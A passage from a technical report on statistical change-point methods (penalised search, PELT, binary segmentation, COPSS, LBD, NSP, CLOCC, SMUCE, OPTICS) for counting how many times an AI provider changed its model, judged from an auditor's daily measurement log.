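The smaller penalty is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978. It adds $\log n$ for each extra parameter, and each change has two, a new mean and a position. The $\log n$ comes from comparing models by the probability they give the data, averaged over all the values their parameters might have taken. With $n$ observations, only a band of values about $1/\sqrt{n}$ wide fits a parameter well, so the average is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ times the probability at the best fit. Taking the logarithm of this factor and doubling it, to match the scale of $\mathcal{C}$,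 gives a penalty of $\log n$ per parameter.

This reasoning works better for a mean than for a position, because the data usually narrow the position of a clear change to a few days out of $n$. The position's factor is therefore nearer $1/n$, and its penalty nearer $2\log n$. Adding $\log n$ for the new mean gives $3\log n$, the larger penalty in the table. This is also the leading term of Zhang and Siegmund's modified BIC, whose full penalty also depends on the segment lengths.

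A penalty must also exceed the reduction in misfit that comes from fitting changes to noise. Akaike's information criterion (AIC) adds 2 per parameter, or 4 per change, however long the log is. Placing one change just before an unusual day and another just after it removes that day's squared deviation from the misfit and adds 8 to the penalty. In about four out of five year-long logs of normal noise with variance 1, at least one day deviates by more than $\sqrt{8}$, so AIC would usually report changes in a year when nothing happened. Under BIC the penalty for the same two changes is $4\log 365$, about 23.6, and fewer than one such log in 2,000 contains a day whose squared deviation exceeds that.

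These penalties assume that the noise has variance 1. In *ggchangepoint*, a guide to the R package of the same name, Yu tested a standard program on 200-point series that differed only in their units. Each had one change of five standard deviations. The program found one change when the noise had a standard deviation of 1, an average of 27 when it was 3, and 76 when it was 10.

The auditor who records what share of 100 daily answers follows the requested format could miss real changes or report false ones, depending on the units. In that log the rate was 90%, then 70%, then 85%. If the auditor records the shares as fractions, splitting the log perfectly into its three periods lowers the misfit by only about 2.6, less than the penalty of 11.8 for a single change, so the method reports none. If the auditor records them as percentages, the noise variance is 9 or more, and the method reports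 false changes. The auditor can avoid both errors by dividing the series by the standard deviation of its noise, estimated from the differences between consecutive days.

Penalty labels also cause confusion. For a series of 200 measurements, the package's "BIC" penalty is $\log 200$, half the value used here, because the package counts one parameter per change. An audit report should therefore state the penalty as a number. Yu also recommends running the search over a range of penalties to see how the count changes. On a simulated series with two changes, the largest penalties gave a count of two and the smallest gave ten. A count that stays the same over a wide range of penalties is more convincing, though the width of the range is not a confidence level.

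### Searching every division of the log

There are 2,048 ways to divide twelve days into segments and more than $10^{109}$ ways to divide 365, so no computer can compare them all one by one. A dynamic programme finds the best division without doing so. Let $F(s)$ be the lowest possible total for the first $s$ days. If the last change before day $s$ comes after day $t$, the best way to divide the first $t$ days does not depend on anything later. This gives

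$$F(s) = \min_{0 \le t < s}\left\{F(t) + \mathcal{C}(\text{days } t+1 \text{ to } s) + \beta\right\}, \qquad F(0) = -\beta.$$

The starting value cancels the penalty that the formula would otherwise charge for the first segment.

With $\beta = 4.97$, the twelve-day log has $F(4) = 0$. For the first eight days, a single segment gives a total of 18, while a change after day 4 gives $0 + 0 + 4.97$, so $F(8) = 4.97$. At day 12 the programme compares every possible last change. The lowest total is $F(12) = 4.97 + 0 + 4.97 = 9.94$, with the last change after day 8. Tracing the choices back from day 12 recovers changes after days 8 and 4.

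For a 365-day log this takes 66,795 segment costs, and the work grows with the square of the length. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, reduce it with a method called PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time). It relies on the fact that splitting a segment never increases the misfit. If

$$F(t) + \mathcal{C}(\text{days } t+1 \text{ to } s) \ge F(s),$$

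then for any later day, putting the last change after day $s$ costs no more than putting it after day $t$. The search can drop $t$ for good.

In the twelve-day log, treating the first six days as one segment gives a misfit of 12, so the left side for $t = 0$ is $-4.97 + 12 = 7.03$. The best total for those six days, with a change after day 4, is 4.97. PELT therefore drops $t = 0$ after day 6 and no longer evaluates the option that the log has no change. Pruning does not affect the final answer.

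PELT's expected running time is proportional to $n$ under several conditions. The most important is that the number of changes grows in proportion to the length of the log. Pruning does little during long stretches without a change, and in the worst case the time is still quadratic. Killick and colleagues point out that this proportional growth need not hold when someone measures a fixed period more often, as an auditor does by switching from daily to hourly probes. Even without pruning, though, an hourly log for a year needs only about 38 million segment costs, which an ordinary computer can handle.

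### Binary segmentation and its repairs

Binary segmentation adds changes one at a time. It finds the best single split of the whole log, keeps the split if it gains enough, and then repeats the search on each side until no piece has a split worth keeping. To rate a split with $a$ days on the left and $b$ on the right, it uses the CUSUM statistic (short for cumulative sum),

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{ab}{a+b}}\;\left|\bar{x}_{\text{left}} - \bar{x}_{\text{right}}\right|.$$

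Kovács, Li and colleagues (2020) note in *Seeded Binary Segmentation* that $T^2$ equals the drop in misfit from the split, so binary segmentation can use the same penalty as the exact search.

The best first split in the twelve-day log is after day 4, with a mean of 0 before it and 1.5 after. This gives $T = \sqrt{32/12} \times 1.5 = 2.45$ and a gain of 6. With a penalty of 4.97, the method accepts this split, then searches days 5 to 12, where a split after day 8 gains 18, and finishes with two changes. With a penalty of 7.45, the first gain is too small, so the method stops and reports no change.

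Exact search finds two changes under the same penalty because it compares two changes directly with none, and the gain of 24 exceeds the total penalty of 14.91. Binary segmentation never makes that comparison. With real noise, its first gain would sometimes rise above 7.45 and sometimes fall below 4.97, so the number of changes it finds could vary between logs with the same underlying changes.

Rollbacks are especially hard for binary segmentation, because the second change cancels the first. Suppose a year-long log has noise of variance 1 and rises by 3 for four days in the middle, about as long as OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 lasted. Marking both ends of the episode lowers the misfit by about 36, which exceeds BIC's penalty of 23.6 for two changes. The best single split next to the episode lowers the misfit by only about 0.4, so binary segmentation would miss the episode.

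The gap also appears in real data. Killick and colleagues applied both searches to hourly wave heights in the North Atlantic from 2005 to 2012 to find switches between calm and stormy periods. PELT found 17 changes, while binary segmentation found 6, with none between 2008 and 2012. Nobody knows the true number, but PELT's exact search fitted the data much better, and binary segmentation still did not capture the seasons properly when forced to return 17 changes.

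Fryzlewicz (2014), in *Wild binary segmentation for multiple change-point detection*, addresses the problem by searching many random intervals of the log. Some of them probably contain only one change, so no other change can cancel it. In the twelve-day log, the interval from day 1 to day 8 contains only the update, and splitting it after day 4 gains 18, which is enough to justify the split under either penalty. The method splits the log where the gain is largest across all the intervals, then repeats on each side. Fryzlewicz recommends 5,000 intervals for logs of up to a few thousand measurements. The default threshold for $T$ is $\sqrt{2\log n}$ times the estimated standard deviation of the noise, equivalent to a penalty of $2\log n$ on a standardised series.

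Seeded binary segmentation replaces the random intervals with a fixed set. In its simplest form, the set contains the whole log, three overlapping intervals of half its length, seven of a quarter, and so on. *Changepoint Detection in Complex Models* (2024) describes the search as splitting the log at the largest gain found in any interval, then repeating on both sides until no gain exceeds the threshold. For the twelve-day log, the half-length intervals cover days 1 to 6, 4 to 9 and 7 to 12. The first and last each contain one change and give a gain of 12, so the method finds both changes even with a penalty of 7.45.

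Kovács and colleagues argue that random intervals are mostly long, which wastes computation when a log has many changes. For a 365-day log, 5,000 random intervals contain roughly 600,000 candidate splits, while the seeded set they recommend contains fewer than 40,000. The seeded set is also fixed, which suits an audit because two people who analyse the same log will search the same intervals. This advantage is probably small, since Fryzlewicz reports that with 5,000 random intervals the result depends very little on which ones are drawn.

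### Choosing the count by prediction

All of these searches still need a penalty or threshold. Zou, Wang and Li (2020), in *Consistent selection of the number of change-points via sample-splitting*, choose the count by prediction error instead. Their procedure, COPSS (Cross-validation with Order-Preserved Sample-Splitting), divides the log into odd-numbered and even-numbered days. For each candidate count $L$, it works as follows:

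1. Find the best $L$ changes in the odd days and calculate the mean of each segment.
2. Use those means to predict the even days, and add up the squared errors.
3. Swap the two halves, repeat, and add the two totals together.

The estimate $\hat K$ is the $L$ with the smallest sum. Taking alternate days keeps the time order and gives both halves nearly the same pattern of changes. Predicting the even days takes the place of a penalty, because a false change improves the fit to the odd days by following their noise but tends to worsen the predictions for the even days, which have different noise.

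In the twelve-day log, both halves are 0, 0, 3, 3, 0, 0, and the total errors for zero, one and two changes are 24, 18 and 0. Three changes would also give an error of 0, but only because these scores have no noise. COPSS finds two changes here even when it searches by binary segmentation, because it fixes the number of splits, so the search cannot stop early. However, the procedure Zou and colleagues describe starts at $L = 1$, so it can never report that nothing changed. An auditor would need to include zero among the candidates.

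Zou and colleagues compared COPSS with penalties on 1,000 simulated logs, each with 2,048 measurements, normally distributed noise and 11 changes. The table gives the share of logs in which each combination found exactly 11 changes. On the scale of the twelve-day example, the penalties are roughly 15, 28 and 42 per change.

| How the count is chosen | Exact search | Wild binary segmentation | Binary segmentation |
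|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty $2\log n$ | 93.5% | 87.6% | 65.7% |
| Penalty $2(\log n)^{1.3}$ | 65.1% | 66.6% | 53.2% |
| Penalty $2(\log n)^{1.5}$ | 18.6% | 20.2% | 16.4% |
| COPSS | 66.2% | 48.1% | 27.7% |

The ordinary BIC penalty clearly does best under these conditions, but its advantage depends on the noise. In the same study, the middle penalty did best when the noise level varied over time, and the heaviest did best when extreme values were common. An auditor rarely knows which case applies. COPSS adapts to the data, but to do so it fits each model to only half of them. With binary segmentation, it counted too many changes in 62% of the logs. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2024) also say, in *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Change-Point Learning via Cross-Validation*, that such criteria can be prone to slight overfitting in finite samples. Their paper shares two authors with the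 original COPSS paper.

COPSS has a more surprising weakness, which appears in the twelve-day log if the update and the rollback both happen one day later. The odd days then read 0, 0, 0, 3, 3, 0 and the even days 0, 0, 3, 3, 0, 0. When COPSS fits two changes to either half, its predictions for two days of the other half are each off by 3, so the squared errors total 36 across both halves. Fitting no change still gives a total of 24, so COPSS now ranks zero changes above two, while exact search with either penalty still finds both changes.

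Pein and Shah (2021), in *Cross-validation for change-point regression*, trace this to the squaring of errors. When a large change falls between an odd day and the even day after it, the squared error on that one day can outweigh all the others. The problem is worst when segments are short or one change is much larger than the others, and it can make the count too high or too low. In their simulations with a single, very large change, COPSS overcounted less than 9% of the time when the change came after an even-numbered observation. Moving the change by one observation raised the rate to about two-thirds.

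They offer two fixes. The first excludes the observations next to each estimated change from the score. The second, their recommended default, sums absolute errors instead of squared ones. With absolute errors, two changes score 12 in the shifted twelve-day log and no change scores 16. The method picks the lower score, so the count is right again.

### What consistency promises

Papers on these methods usually justify them by proving consistency, which means that

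$$\mathbb{P}(\hat K = K) \to 1 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty.$$

The proofs need every change to be large enough and far enough from its neighbours. Let $\kappa$ be the smallest jump, in standard deviations of the noise, and $\delta$ the shortest distance between neighbouring changes or between a change and an end of the log. The typical condition is

$$\kappa\sqrt{\delta} \ge C\sqrt{\log n}$$

for a sufficiently large constant $C$. If the smallest jump is half as big, the shortest segment must be four times as long. Some condition of this kind is unavoidable. Jang and Walther (2024), in *Fast and Optimal Changepoint Detection and Localization using Bonferroni Triplets*, cite a proof that no consistent estimator exists when $\kappa\sqrt{\delta}$ falls below a certain multiple of $\sqrt{\log n}$.

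For jumps of a fixed size, Fryzlewicz's theorems require the spacing between changes to exceed the order of $n^{3/4}$ for plain binary segmentation, but only to be of order $\log n$ for the wild version. For a 365-day log, $n^{3/4}$ is about 84 and $\log n$ is about 6. These are not thresholds in days, because the theorems leave the multiplying constants open, but they show how differently the two methods treat short segments. Madrid Padilla, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal nonparametric change point detection and localization*, report critical errors in Fryzlewicz's proofs and derive their own results for series in which any feature of the distribution may change, not just the mean. Their theorem for plain binary segmentation requires even wider spacing, above the order of $n^{9/10}$ for changes of a fixed size.

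The theorem for COPSS has a gap too. According to Pein and Shah, its proof works only if every change comes after an even-numbered observation, a condition missing from the theorem. A provider is about as likely to ship an update on an odd day as on an even one. Pein and Shah prove consistency without that condition for the version that leaves out observations next to the estimated changes.

Even a correct proof of consistency does not establish how likely $\hat K$ is to be right for one finite log. A method that returns 7 for every log with fewer than a million measurements and uses a consistent estimator for longer ones is itself consistent, but its answer for a 365-day log is worthless. Real methods are far more sensible, but consistency does not guarantee that they behave sensibly at $n = 365$.

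Some theorems do bound the error at each $n$, but the bounds can be too loose to use. Fryzlewicz's bound for wild binary segmentation has one term with an unspecified constant and another that depends on the number of random intervals. With 5,000 intervals and changes 30 days apart in a year-long log, the second term alone allows an error rate of 29%. The true error rate may be much lower, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

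The auditor also can't check the condition on $\kappa$ and $\delta$, because it concerns the changes that the analysis is supposed to find. Jang and Walther point out that a single change too small to meet the condition removes the guarantee for the whole log, even if all the other changes are obvious. A provider that ships two major updates and one barely visible adjustment may produce such a log. Some methods do offer more limited finite-sample guarantees. SMUCE, for example, bounds the probability of counting too many changes.

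The limit is a poor guide for COPSS for another reason as well. In Pein and Shah's analysis, the gap in the criterion between the true count and a count with one false change added grows only like $\log\log n$ when segment lengths grow like $\log n$. Since $\log\log n$ is about 1.8 for 365 measurements and 2.6 for a million, collecting more data does very little to separate the true count from the next one up.

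Sun and Liu (2026), in *OPTICS*, tested how often this kind of estimate is correct by running COPSS with binary segmentation on 500 simulated logs and ranking the candidate counts by prediction error. The true count had the lowest prediction error, and so became $\hat K$, in 55.8% of the runs. In the other runs, its error was typically only slightly above the lowest.

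## What can be guaranteed about the number of changes?

Consistency doesn't give an auditor an error rate for a single year's log. Some methods do give one, for logs of any length and under weak assumptions about the data, but only for claims that at least a certain number of changes occurred. An auditor can therefore use a log to show that a provider's list of two updates is too short, but can't show that the list is complete without further assumptions.

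### Why upper bounds fail

In September 2026 Hore and Ramdas proved a theorem about distribution-free upper bounds on $K$, meaning bounds that are valid whatever the distributions of the measurements. For every possible log, such a bound $U$ must satisfy

$$\mathbb{P}(U = n-1) \geq 1-\alpha.$$

$K$ can be at most $n-1$, so an upper bound of $n-1$ excludes nothing. With 365 daily measurements and 95% confidence, the bound must be 364 at least 95% of the time, even for a log in which every measurement is the same. This probability is only over the random numbers that the method draws. A method that draws none always gives the same answer for the same log, so it must return 364 every time.

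The proof uses a system that changes every day by an amount too small to detect. Suppose exactly 90 of the auditor's 100 answers follow the requested format on each of 365 days. The system may never have changed, or the score on day $i$ may be 91 with probability $\eta_i$ and 90 otherwise, where every $\eta_i$ is below one in a million and no two are equal. In the second case, each day's distribution differs from the previous day's, so $K = 364$, and a valid 95% upper bound has to be 364 with probability at least 95%. But the log consists entirely of 90s with probability above 99.96%, so the bound has to be 364 for that log, even when it comes from a system that never changed. The same construction works for any other log if each day's distribution puts nearly all its probability on the value that the auditor recorded.

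By the same argument, a distribution-free 95% confidence set for $K$ must include 364 at least 95% of the time, so a useful two-sided set, such as the one OPTICS is meant to produce, needs further assumptions. Jang and Walther also consider single estimates of $K$ meaningless without such assumptions.

No regulator would care about a shift of one in a million, and if we assume that shifts this small don't occur, we can put an upper bound on the number of changes. The assumption has to come from outside the log, because the log looks the same with or without such shifts.

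The idea goes back to *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* (Donoho, 1988). One application is counting the peaks of a probability curve. A smooth curve with one peak can gain a hundred tiny ones that no realistic sample would reveal, so data can show that a curve has at least two peaks but not that it has at most two. Donoho's procedure collects all the distributions compatible with the data at confidence $1-\alpha$ and takes the smallest value of the quantity of interest among them. This is a lower bound on the true value if the collection contains the true distribution. Similarly, each lower bound on $K$ below is the smallest number of changes compatible with the log.

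### Counting intervals that each contain a change

Hore and Ramdas describe a simple lower bound. The auditor splits the year in half and tests each half for a change, allowing a 2.5% error rate per test. The number of halves where the test detects a change is a valid 95% lower bound, because the chance of any false alarm is at most 5% and no change is counted twice. But the bound cannot exceed two, and it wastes most of the information in the log.

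Jang and Walther apply the same idea to thousands of overlapping intervals. Their method, Lean Bonferroni Changepoint Detection (LBD), takes three time points $s < m < e$ and compares the average of the measurements from $s+1$ to $m$ with the average from $m+1$ to $e$. For normal noise with known standard deviation $\sigma$, the test statistic $T$ is the CUSUM statistic of binary segmentation divided by $\sigma$. If nothing changed between $s$ and $e$, $T$ is distributed as the absolute value of a standard normal variable, whatever happened elsewhere in the log. A large $T$ is evidence that the interval contains a change.

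A year of daily data contains about 8.1 million such triplets. If all of them were tested, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error among the tests, would require $T$ to exceed about 5.8 at the 5% level. LBD tests only a selected grid of triplets, roughly 35,000 for a 365-day log, chosen so that some triplet lies close to any pair of neighbouring segments. It also gives each test on long stretches a larger share of the error, because there are far fewer tests on long stretches than on short ones. For a log of this length, the threshold is about 4.9 if the shorter side of the triplet lasts less than a week and about 4.0 if it lasts 39 days or more.

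The probability that any of the resulting intervals is a false alarm is at most $\alpha$, however many changes the log contains. Because overlapping intervals might contain the same change, the auditor gets a lower bound on the number of changes by counting the intervals in the largest set where no two overlap. To find such a set, the auditor goes through the intervals in order of their end dates and keeps each one that starts after the last kept interval ends. The count is also the smallest number of changes needed for every interval to contain at least one.

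This count can be far below $K$ even if LBD detects every change. Suppose a log has changes after days 60, 120, 180, 240 and 300, each only just large enough to detect. Detecting the change after day 120 takes all the data between its neighbours, so its interval runs from about day 61 to day 179. The interval for the next change runs from about day 121 to day 239. A single change between days 121 and 179 could explain both. The largest set of disjoint intervals contains the three around days 60, 180 and 300, so the lower bound is 3 when $K$ is 5. With many such changes, the bound is about $K/2$.

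Larger changes keep the intervals from overlapping. The strength of the evidence for a change grows with the jump times the square root of the number of days, so a jump $\sqrt 2$ times larger needs only half as many days. Each interval then needs to reach only halfway to the neighbouring changes. Jang and Walther prove that if every jump exceeds the detection threshold by a factor of $\sqrt 2$, the lower bound equals $K$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$ in long logs.

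When an update is quickly rolled back, LBD may detect a change without being able to count both. In the four-day episode from the discussion of binary segmentation, the level rises by three standard deviations and then returns. LBD has about an 80% chance of finding this episode in a 365-day log. To count both the update and the rollback, it needs two disjoint intervals that share those four days between them, and it usually won't find both. If it finds only one, the auditor can report only that at least one change occurred.

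In Jang and Walther's simulations, with 10,000 logs per setting and a permitted error of 10%, the method was conservative. When nothing changed, it reported a change in 1.0 to 1.3% of logs. The lower bound averaged 8.5 for a standard test series with 11 changes, and 8.7 for one with 13 changes in which the level alternates every ten measurements. It came much closer on a staircase-shaped series with 14 changes, averaging 13.4. LBD can also use the ranks of the measurements instead of their values. This version doesn't assume normal noise, only that the measurements are in random order wherever nothing changes, but it mainly detects shifts in level.

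*Narrowest Significance Pursuit* (NSP; Fryzlewicz, 2023) looks for the shortest intervals that must contain a change. It draws many intervals from the log and fits a constant to each. To measure the fit, it sums the deviations from the constant over stretches within the interval, divides each sum by the square root of the stretch's length, and takes the largest result. It chooses the constant that makes this largest result as small as possible. If the result is still above a threshold $\lambda$, the interval must contain a change. NSP keeps the shortest such interval, shortens it further if it can, and repeats the search on both sides.

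All the intervals share one threshold, $\lambda$. Where nothing changed, NSP could have chosen the true level as its constant, so the best constant leaves a deviation no larger than the noise would produce. A false alarm can therefore occur only if the noise exceeds $\lambda$ somewhere in the log. For 365 days of normal noise and a 5% error rate, Fryzlewicz's formula gives $\lambda \approx 4.3$ standard deviations. If NSP returns $R$ disjoint intervals, then $K \geq R$ with at least 95% confidence.

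The same reasoning works if the level follows a straight line or depends on other recorded variables, so NSP can allow for gradual trends. Allowing for trends affects the count. Fryzlewicz reanalysed 103 quarters of US real interest rates, for which earlier researchers had preferred a model with three changes. NSP found two intervals and no evidence of a third change when the level had to be constant between changes, but only one interval when the level could follow a straight line. An auditor should therefore state what counts as unchanged behaviour before counting departures from it.

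NSP's generality makes it less able to detect changes. In simulated series with 13 changes, where the level alternated every ten measurements, its standard version found an average of 3.3 intervals, compared with 8.7 for LBD. Using thresholds obtained by simulation raised NSP's average to 6.8.

### Testing every possible set of dates

CLOCC (Conformal LOwer bound on Changepoint Count) is Hore and Ramdas's method. It assumes that the measurements within each segment are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely, and that different segments are independent. The measurements can be numbers, images, or whole replies, as long as the auditor can compute a score from them.

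CLOCC tests each count $k$ in turn, starting from zero:

1. For every possible set of $k$ change dates, cut the log into $k+1$ segments and shuffle the measurements within each segment, without moving any between segments.
2. Compute a score for the real log and for each shuffled version, using a score that tends to be low when the real order contains a pattern that the proposed dates do not explain. The p-value for those dates is the share of shuffles with a score at least as low as the real one.
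3. Take the largest p-value over all sets of $k$ dates.

The lower bound $L$ is the smallest $k$ whose largest p-value, over all proposed sets of $k$ change dates, exceeds $\alpha$. If the proposed dates are correct, shuffling within the segments does not change the distribution of the log, so the p-value is at or below $\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$. The auditor does not know which dates are correct and so rejects $k$ only if every set of $k$ dates is rejected. No Bonferroni correction is needed, because rejecting the true count $K$ requires rejecting the correct dates. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, $K$ is not rejected and $L \le K$.

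The p-value for zero changes can be worked out by hand for the earlier twelve-day log, which has four scores of 0, then four of 3, then four of 0. Let the test statistic be the number of times that neighbouring days within a segment differ. With no change dates, the whole log is one segment, and it has two such switches. Of the 495 ways to arrange four 3s among eight 0s, only 12 have two switches or fewer, so the p-value is $12/495 = 0.024$ and CLOCC rejects zero changes at the 5% level.

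If there was only one change, it could have come after any of the first eleven days. If it came after day 4, the second segment has four 3s followed by four 0s, with one switch between values. Only 2 of the 70 possible arrangements have so few switches, so the p-value is 0.029. If the change came after day 3, the second segment has a 0, four 3s and four 0s. Nine of the 126 possible arrangements have two switches or fewer, so the p-value is 0.071. CLOCC cannot reject a single change after day 3, so $L = 1$ although $K = 2$. If each of the three stretches lasted eight days instead of four, CLOCC would reject every one-change explanation and $L$ would be 2.

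Hore and Ramdas also prove that CLOCC is universal, meaning that any valid distribution-free lower bound, including the rank version of LBD, is CLOCC with some choice of score. The proof reproduces another method's bound exactly by using a score that is 1 if the proposed number of changes is at least that bound and 0 if it is smaller. So an auditor who wants a better distribution-free bound only needs to look for a better score. The result does not imply that any particular score is good, and a poor one can leave the bound at zero even when the log contains many changes.

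The best score depends on the true dates and distributions, which the auditor does not know. Hore and Ramdas recommend estimating both from the odd-numbered measurements, then running CLOCC on the even-numbered ones with a score that compares the proposed dates with the estimated ones. Any change-point method can provide the estimate. A wrong estimate may make $L$ too low, but it does not reduce the coverage of $L$.

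Computing time is a more serious obstacle, because a year-long log has far too many possible sets of dates to test. CLOCC can stop at the first count it fails to reject, but a log with three changes may still require about eight million p-values, each based on hundreds of shuffles. A faster version, CLOCC-SEG, tests each of the 66,795 possible segments once. It then combines the p-values of the segments in each division using Fisher's method, which adds their logarithms, so a dynamic programme like the one for penalised search can find the largest p-value for each count.

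To keep their experiments manageable, Hore and Ramdas assumed that changes could occur only at every fiftieth measurement. In simulated series of 1,000 normally distributed measurements with two to five changes, the 90% lower bound equalled $K$ in 92 to 96% of runs and exceeded it in at most about 3%. The bound was looser when the jumps were smaller. For a sequence of handwritten digits in which the digit changed four times, the bound was valid in 98% of runs and usually equal to 4. The experiment closest to an audit used 1,500 written reviews in which the share of positive ones changed four times. The segments overlapped heavily in sentiment, and the bound was often 3 or 4.

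The grid makes these results less relevant to an audit, because a provider can ship an update on any day. If the true date is not on the grid, CLOCC never tests the correct division of the log. It may then reject every division with $K$ changes and return a bound that is too high, so the guarantee no longer holds. An auditor who does not know the possible dates has to search every date. Exchangeability within segments is also hard to meet in a daily log, and Hore and Ramdas leave dependence over time to future work.

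### How large and how long must a change be?

A lower bound of zero tells the auditor little without the detectability floor, the smallest and shortest change that the method could have found. Take a jump of $\kappa$ noise standard deviations with $a$ unchanged days before it and $b$ after it. Jang and Walther show that LBD detects a single change of this kind if

$$\kappa\sqrt{\frac{ab}{a+b}} \;\geq\; \sqrt{2\log\frac{n}{\min(a,b)}},$$

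with a small extra margin. The right-hand side is the price of not knowing the date, and it is higher for short stretches because a log contains more places where they could be. They also prove that no test can reliably detect changes that fall short of the threshold by a similar margin, so the formula describes a limit of the data as well as of LBD.

For $n = 365$ and 30 days on each side, the square root on the left is $\sqrt{15} = 3.87$ and the right-hand side is $\sqrt{2\log(365/30)} = 2.24$. The jump must therefore be at least $2.24/3.87 = 0.58$ standard deviations. This minimum rises to about 1.5 with 7 days on each side and about 4.9 with one day.

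The formula is asymptotic, meaning that it describes very long logs, and it leaves out an extra margin that matters in a log of 365 days. The table compares it with two floors, which are the smallest jumps that give an 80% chance of detection. The first is for a single test at the 5% level on a date that the auditor knows in advance. The second uses LBD's actual thresholds for a 365-day log with a total error rate of 5%, and assumes that the change falls on a date in LBD's grid. All jumps are in noise standard deviations.

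| Unchanged days on each side | Asymptotic formula | Date known in advance | LBD, 365-day log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 8.2 |

At 30 days, the formula gives a lower floor than a test that is given the date of the change, which cannot be right for a real log at these error rates. The formula is better for seeing how the floor changes with duration, while the last column is more realistic for planning an audit. If the auditor's daily share of correctly formatted answers has a standard deviation of 3 points, LBD needs a shift of about 4 points for 30-day stretches, 10 points for a week and 25 points for one day.

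These floors apply to detecting one change. For counting changes in disjoint intervals, Jang and Walther's factor of $\sqrt 2$ raises the asymptotic figures to about 0.8, 2.1 and 6.9. The threshold is higher still if the auditor wants to find every change and the number of changes grows with the length of the log.

The floor also lets an auditor report evidence in a provider's favour without needing an upper bound on $K$. If LBD finds nothing, the auditor can report that LBD would have had an 80% chance of detecting any given 4-point shift with 30 stable days on each side. This holds even if smaller changes occurred elsewhere in the log, because each test uses only the days in its own interval.

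### What it takes to get an upper bound

An upper bound on $K$ requires a minimum size and duration for every change. Frick, Munk and Sieling (2013), in *Multiscale Change-Point Inference*, show how such minimums enter the calculation. Their method, SMUCE (Simultaneous Multiscale Change-point Estimator), considers every possible step function, meaning a level that stays constant between jumps. For normal noise with standard deviation 1, it tests a candidate by computing

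$$T_n = \max_{I}\left(\frac{\left|\sum_{i \in I}(Y_i - \mu_I)\right|}{\sqrt{|I|}} - \sqrt{2\log\frac{en}{|I|}}\right),$$

where $I$ runs over all intervals on which the candidate is constant, $\mu_I$ is its level there and $|I|$ is the number of measurements. The subtracted term corrects for the fact that a log contains more short intervals than long ones. A candidate passes if $T_n \leq q$, and SMUCE's estimate $\hat K$ is the smallest number of jumps in any candidate that passes.

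The auditor chooses $q$ so that the true step function passes with probability at least $1-\alpha$. When it does, the smallest passing count cannot exceed $K$, so $\hat K$ is a valid lower bound:

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat K > K) \leq \alpha.$$

For normal noise this holds at any log length.

The probability of counting too few changes depends on the log. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest jump in standard deviations and $d$ the number of measurements in the shortest segment. Frick and colleagues prove that

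$$\mathbb{P}(\hat K < K) \leq 2K\left[\exp\left(-\frac{1}{8}\left(\frac{\Delta\sqrt d}{2\sqrt 2} - q - \sqrt{2\log\frac{2en}{d}}\right)_+^2\right) + \exp\left(-\frac{d\Delta^2}{16}\right)\right],$$

where the subscript $+$ replaces a negative value with zero. If the auditor assumes values for $\Delta$ and $d$, the right-hand side limits the probability that $\hat K$ is too low. The estimate then also serves as an upper bound, with that probability as its error rate.

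Suppose the auditor assumes that every change in a 365-day log is at least three standard deviations and every segment lasts at least 80 days. At most four segments fit into the year, so $K$ cannot exceed 3 regardless of the data. With $q = 1$, the probability of undercounting is at most about 7%. If $\hat K = 2$, the auditor can report with 93% confidence that there were at most two changes. This rules out only $K = 3$, because the assumed segment length already rules out higher counts.

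The bound is also very loose for shorter segments. If the minimum is 30 days instead of 80, the right-hand side exceeds 1, so the bound guarantees nothing, even though jumps of three standard deviations that last a month are easy to detect. Fryzlewicz proves a result for NSP that is more useful in some cases. If the changes are large enough and far enough apart, NSP returns exactly $K$ intervals whenever the noise stays below $\lambda$. The auditor's original example meets these conditions. With a noise standard deviation of 5 points, the drop from 90% to 70% after day 80 is four standard deviations and the rise to 85% after day 230 is three. A version of NSP that checks every interval would therefore return exactly two intervals in at least 95% of such logs. But the auditor can treat the number of intervals as an upper bound on the number of changes only if they know that any other changes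 would also have met the conditions.

Statisticians call a confidence statement honest if its stated level holds for every possibility in a class at once. Frick and colleagues point out that honesty is impossible over the class of all step functions, because jumps and segments can be arbitrarily small. They recover honesty for long logs by restricting the class to functions for which $d\Delta^2$ is large compared with $\log(n/d)$.

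Auditors who want more confidence from SMUCE also risk undercounting changes. A stricter $\alpha$ means a larger $q$, so more step functions pass the test, including ones with fewer jumps. In the 80-day example, raising $q$ from 1 to 2 increases the limit on undercounting from about 7% to 28%. In an illustration with eight changes, Frick and colleagues found that SMUCE counted them correctly for every $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 0.9, which excludes the conventional 0.05.

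This does no harm to a lower bound, since "at least six" is still true when $K$ is eight. It does matter for SMUCE's intervals for the dates of the changes, because they all assume that $\hat K$ is correct. Fryzlewicz tested them at a nominal 90% level on series whose level alternated every ten measurements. SMUCE's intervals all contained a true change in only 24 of 100 runs, compared with 100 of 100 for NSP.

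Frick and colleagues suggest choosing $q$ to balance the two errors, which maximises the guaranteed probability that $\hat K = K$. This again requires assuming values for $\Delta$ and $d$. A provider could set the minimum duration by committing to keep each version in service for a stated time. The minimum size is harder to justify, because it depends on how much an unknown update would change the auditor's measurements.

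## How is a two-sided confidence set for the count built, and does it hold?

OPTICS (Order-Preserved Test-Inverse Confidence Set), which Sun and Liu published in March 2026, returns a set of counts meant to contain $K$ with a stated probability. It builds on COPSS, which chooses the count with the lowest prediction error. Under COPSS, the true count often has the second-lowest error, close to the lowest, so OPTICS keeps every count whose error is not clearly higher than the lowest.

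*Cross-Validation with Confidence* (Lei, 2017) proposed this kind of set for choosing among regression models. An overly complex model can beat the right one by luck on the test data, and Lei points out that dividing the data into more parts does not solve this. Testing whether the difference in error is larger than chance would produce can account for that luck.

### From prediction errors to a set of counts

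Suppose the log has $n$ measurements, half of them odd-numbered and half even-numbered, and let $m = n/2$. For each candidate count $k$ from 1 to a chosen maximum $K_{\max}$, OPTICS works as follows:

1. Fit $k$ changes to the odd-numbered measurements and calculate the mean of each segment.
2. Use those means as predictions $\hat\mu_{k,1}, \dots, \hat\mu_{k,m}$ for the even-numbered measurements $y_1, \dots, y_m$.
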